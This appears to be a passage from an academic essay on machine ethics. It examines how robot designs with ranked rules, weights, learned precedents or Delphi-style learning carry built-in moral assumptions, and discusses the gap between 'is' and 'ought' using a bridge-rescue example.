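If an absolutist decides to wait in spite of one swimmer, that precedent ranks the person on the bridge above one swimmer. It doesn't settle a case with two swimmers, because the second swimmer is a new fact in favour of charging. The absolutist has to give the same verdict again for two swimmers, three swimmers and so on without end, although they regard it as a single ban.

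Abel and colleagues' robot assigns probabilities to candidate views, and it can learn any of the three views if all three are on its list. Two reliable verdicts would be enough, since a verdict on the 1% case identifies the absolutist and one on the first 40% case separates the other two. But the robot also needs a number for how bad a push is according to each view. If the designer represents the absolutist's ban as a loss of a million lives, a robot with only 1% confidence in the absolutist's view will still wait in all five cases, but a modest number would not represent a ban.

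A large neural network could probably learn any of the three views from enough verdicts. With only five, it would rely on whatever moral outlook it absorbed from its earlier training. That outlook isn't neutral, even though nobody chose it as a theory.

### Do rewards and rules take sides?

The exercise also weakens the contrast Dargasz draws. Rewards can reproduce the pluralist's verdicts if the penalty for a death caused by the robot is twice the reward for saving a life. Dargasz's own moral reward function penalizes the robot for pushing someone in but not for an accidental fall, and this distinction between what an agent does and what merely happens is typical of deontology. Rewards cannot reproduce the absolutist's verdicts, for the same reason that bounded weights cannot.

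Fixed rules are flexible too. A designer could write "charge if and only if this saves more lives on average", a rule any maximizer would accept. The robot would need a fact about expected lives in its description of the case, but so would a robot that learns reasons. If a list of reasons is neutral because it can include any fact, a list of rules is neutral in the same way.

Dargasz notes that the hand-written supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues and the robot that learns reasons both settle conflicts by an explicit order of rules. They differ in where the order comes from, and the robot can also take on positive tasks such as a rescue. Learning the order from an authority is an advantage when nobody knows the right order in advance. But it only changes who sets the parameters, and the moral theories an agent can follow depend on which parameters there are.

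### Where the moral choices enter

Besides the verdicts, at least seven choices affect an agent's morals. The table shows who makes each one. "Expert" means the person who draws the graph of reasons, and "authority" means that the authority decides through verdicts, within the limits the others set.

| Choice | Ranked rules | Weights | GenEth | Precedents | Probabilities | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
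| Labels | Designer | Expert | Ethicist | Designer | Designer | Writers of the examples |
| Action types | Designer | Expert | Ethicist | Designer | Designer | User who asks |
| Acceptable risk | Designer, then authority | Expert, then authority | Ethicist | Designer, then authority | Designer, then authority | Crowdworkers |
| Tie-breaking | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | Researchers |
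| Meaning of silence | Designer | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Designer | Does not arise |
| Form of the parameters | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | Researchers |
| Choice of authority | Designer or owner | Designer or owner | Designer or owner | Designer or owner | Designer or owner | Researchers |

Dargasz considers a river in which both people and animals can drown. If the only label is "a living being is drowning", the robot has an equally strong duty to both, and it might save a nearby dog before a child farther away. If the label covers only people, the robot will ignore the dog. With separate labels, the authority can teach it to rescue both and to put people first. The first two designs settle the moral status of dogs without the authority's input. In the experiments of Alcaraz and colleagues, the graph alone settled most cases even with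 equal weights, so an expert who draws the graph may decide more than the authority does.

**Action types.** Dargasz defines the duty to rescue as a duty to rescue as quickly as possible, so the robot can't take a slightly longer route to drop off its package on the way. That seems right if the person is drowning. Dargasz suggests that the detour may be fine if the people in the water are in no danger and just can't climb out by themselves. But the robot always puts moral duties before its task, so the authority can't teach it to make this exception. Most people probably don't live by such a strict rule, and a company that sells delivery robots might not want it either.

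Even the absolutist needs someone to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. A robot that moves near people always has some chance of bumping into one of them, so a ban on any risk at all would stop it from moving near people. If the robot's sensors report "person in the path" only when a collision is more likely than one in a thousand, the engineer who set that limit has made the decision.

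When its rules conflict and nobody has ranked them yet, Dargasz's robot picks one at random. Even this random choice favours some moral views over others, because they disagree about which mistakes are worst. To the absolutist, the robot has a 50% chance of doing something it must never do. A robot that waited by default would be safe by the absolutist's standards, but it would let swimmers drown until the maximizer corrected it.

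The designer has to decide whether to treat silence as approval or as no information, and this choice determines which mistakes the robot makes when nobody objects.

The form of the parameters is the choice most easily mistaken for a purely technical one. A ranking suits people with strict priorities, while a sum suits people who trade one thing off against another. Extra labels can bring either form closer to other views, but someone has to know in advance that those labels will be needed.

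**Choice of authority.** Even if a robot learned perfectly, it would turn out very differently depending on whether it learned from the maximizer or the absolutist. Dargasz warns that relying on public opinion could also introduce a moral theory implicitly. If majority approval is all that makes a verdict correct, the designer has adopted a form of moral relativism, perhaps without noticing.

GenEth leaves the most to its authority, since the ethicist supplies the duties and scores as well as the verdicts. In the other explicit designs, the authority mostly answers questions that someone else wrote. Delphi has no explicit labels, but its researchers still decided which collections of judgements to use and how to turn them into yes-or-no questions.

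### From what people judge to what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that what people do or believe doesn't establish what is right. This objection would apply even to a learner that reproduced its authority's judgements perfectly. Their example of the danger is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied in kind until Microsoft shut it down.

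Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Kim and colleagues use a version from Daniel Singer, who holds that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. For example, "many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive, so it doesn't by itself establish the moral claim that "lying is unethical". In the bridge example, the premise is that the authority judged that the robot should have gone to the rescue, and the conclusion is that it should have gone. The premise is descriptive even though the judgement is about what should happen, because it only reports that the authority made that judgement.

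One can close the gap by adding the premise that the robot ought to do what the authority judges right. Kim and colleagues accept that this premise makes the argument valid, but they point out that copying this authority then needs its own justification. The learning algorithm can't provide one, because it treats the authority's verdicts as correct from the start.

Choosing better judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues cite research on people who act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for instance by favouring their own group or overlooking wrongdoing they profit from. They also cite studies in which professional ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as laypeople. A designer already needs some moral principles to tell good training verdicts from bad ones, and getting those principles from the same verdicts would be circular.

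Hooker and Kim add that an intuition isn't an argument, and that people build machines such as self-driving cars partly to avoid human error. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a driver who crashes while reading a text message has made a mistake of attention, which better sensors could prevent without anyone changing their view of right and wrong. Hooker and Kim's evidence against ethicists is also indirect. As they admit in a footnote, the review they rely on examined whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions. The studies Kim and colleagues cite in the later paper are more relevant, since several of them tested philosophers' judgements directly.

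### Principles instead of verdicts

Kim and colleagues want designers to start from principles with an independent justification, and to use machine learning only to learn facts. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, the shop would lock its watches away and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the theft is wrong under this principle. The principle determines what to test, and a survey of shop owners can establish how they would react without asking anyone whether theft is wrong.

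This avoids the gap, but it also makes moral assumptions, and does so more openly. Kim and colleagues add a duty to respect other people's autonomy and a duty to maximize utility among the actions that pass the other tests. They don't argue that their approach is better than other traditions, and they describe its principles as illustrations.

It is also unclear whether the principles protect the person on the bridge. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking hard might cause a crash, but it doesn't violate the second driver's autonomy, because even a likely crash isn't certain. Not braking does violate the pedestrian's autonomy, so the driver should brake.

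By the same reasoning, charging across the bridge at a 90% risk would pass the test, since the person might keep their footing. If waiting passes too, the robot chooses by the duty to maximize utility and so gives the maximizer's verdict in all five cases. The absolutist would be appalled, and so might many people who at first accepted the principle.

They might then want to change the principle so that it takes high risks more seriously. But they would be using a judgement about a particular case to correct a principle, which is the other half of Rawls's procedure. Kim and colleagues have good grounds for refusing to treat such judgements as proof, but it is much harder to avoid using them as evidence, because few people would keep a principle that leads to terrible answers in particular cases.

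Kim and colleagues concede that learning from the bottom up doesn't have to confuse "is" with "ought", particularly if ethical principles are used to validate what the machine has learned. A designer could let the pluralist teach the robot and then check the results against a few principles. When the results and the principles conflict, someone has to look at the case and decide which to follow. That takes more work than either method alone, and people can still disagree about the outcome.

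### Justifiable conduct instead of moral truth

Dargasz replies instead that the robot is supposed to act in ways that people can justify, rather than reach decisions that are correct in an absolute sense. An action is justifiable if normative reasons support it sufficiently. People act justifiably all the time without knowing which moral theory is true.

The reply works against anyone who demands that a robot first solve moral philosophy. It is less successful at closing the gap between "is" and "ought", because "justifiable" is a moral word too. A robot that learned from a bigoted authority could give a reason for everything it did, but the reasons would be bad. Dargasz therefore requires the robot's reasoning to be "sound", but acknowledges that nobody could say conclusively what counts as sound without access to the moral truth, so the quality of the reasoning still depends on the authority.

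Dargasz suggests that ethicists could take part in the feedback, and that the robot could start with some reasons and priorities that a wide range of ethical theories support. Both suggestions seem sensible, though they give up some of the original neutrality. On almost every theory, a drowning person is a reason to act, but theories differ much more about when that reason justifies putting someone else at risk, so a starting set with broad support would not settle the hard case.

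A more modest version of the reply is easier to defend. The designer could claim only that the robot carries out a particular authority's judgements, that people can find out what those judgements were, and that there is a fair way to challenge them. The designer would not have to claim that the authority is right, but would still have to explain why this authority is entitled to decide. That is a question of legitimacy, which a learning method cannot settle.

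### Are assumptions better when people can see them?

Since no design avoids all moral assumptions, it matters whether people can find and change them. The robot with ranked rules has an advantage over a neural network here, because anyone who reads its list of labels can see that risk isn't on it. People discovered many of Delphi's built-in attitudes only by typing in thousands of questions.

Contradictory verdicts can also expose a missing label, as they do in GenEth. If the maximizer tells the two-label robot to charge at a 1% risk and to wait at 90%, a designer who investigates the conflict will soon think of risk. Hand-written rules are just as easy to read as learned ones, so the advantage of learning is the steady supply of verdicts that might conflict with the rule and alert the designer.

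But this works only when an assumption clashes with the authority's view. The absolutist could train the same robot for years without a contradiction, because that view doesn't depend on the size of the risk. No one would notice the missing label until a different authority took over. Likewise, an agent with additive weights may agree with the absolutist in every case until a ferry sinks and leaves sixty people in the water.

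The authority may also see an assumption and be unable to change it. A correction can alter a priority or a weight, but in most of these designs it can't add a label or replace a sum with a ranking. For that, the authority has to persuade the designer, who may have sold the robot and stopped working on it. GenEth handles this better because the ethicist can add a feature during a session. Other designs could include something similar, such as a button for reporting that the description leaves out something important. Even a person with no technical knowledge could then challenge the labels.

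Designers could test for these limits before deployment. They could write simple programs that judge cases as a maximizer, an absolutist and a pluralist would, use each program to train a copy of the agent, and count how many of the program's verdicts the agent fails to learn. This needs no human judges and would take little more work than the experiments with programmed judges that researchers already run. A hospital or a delivery company could then see which moral views its agent can't learn while there is still time to add a label.
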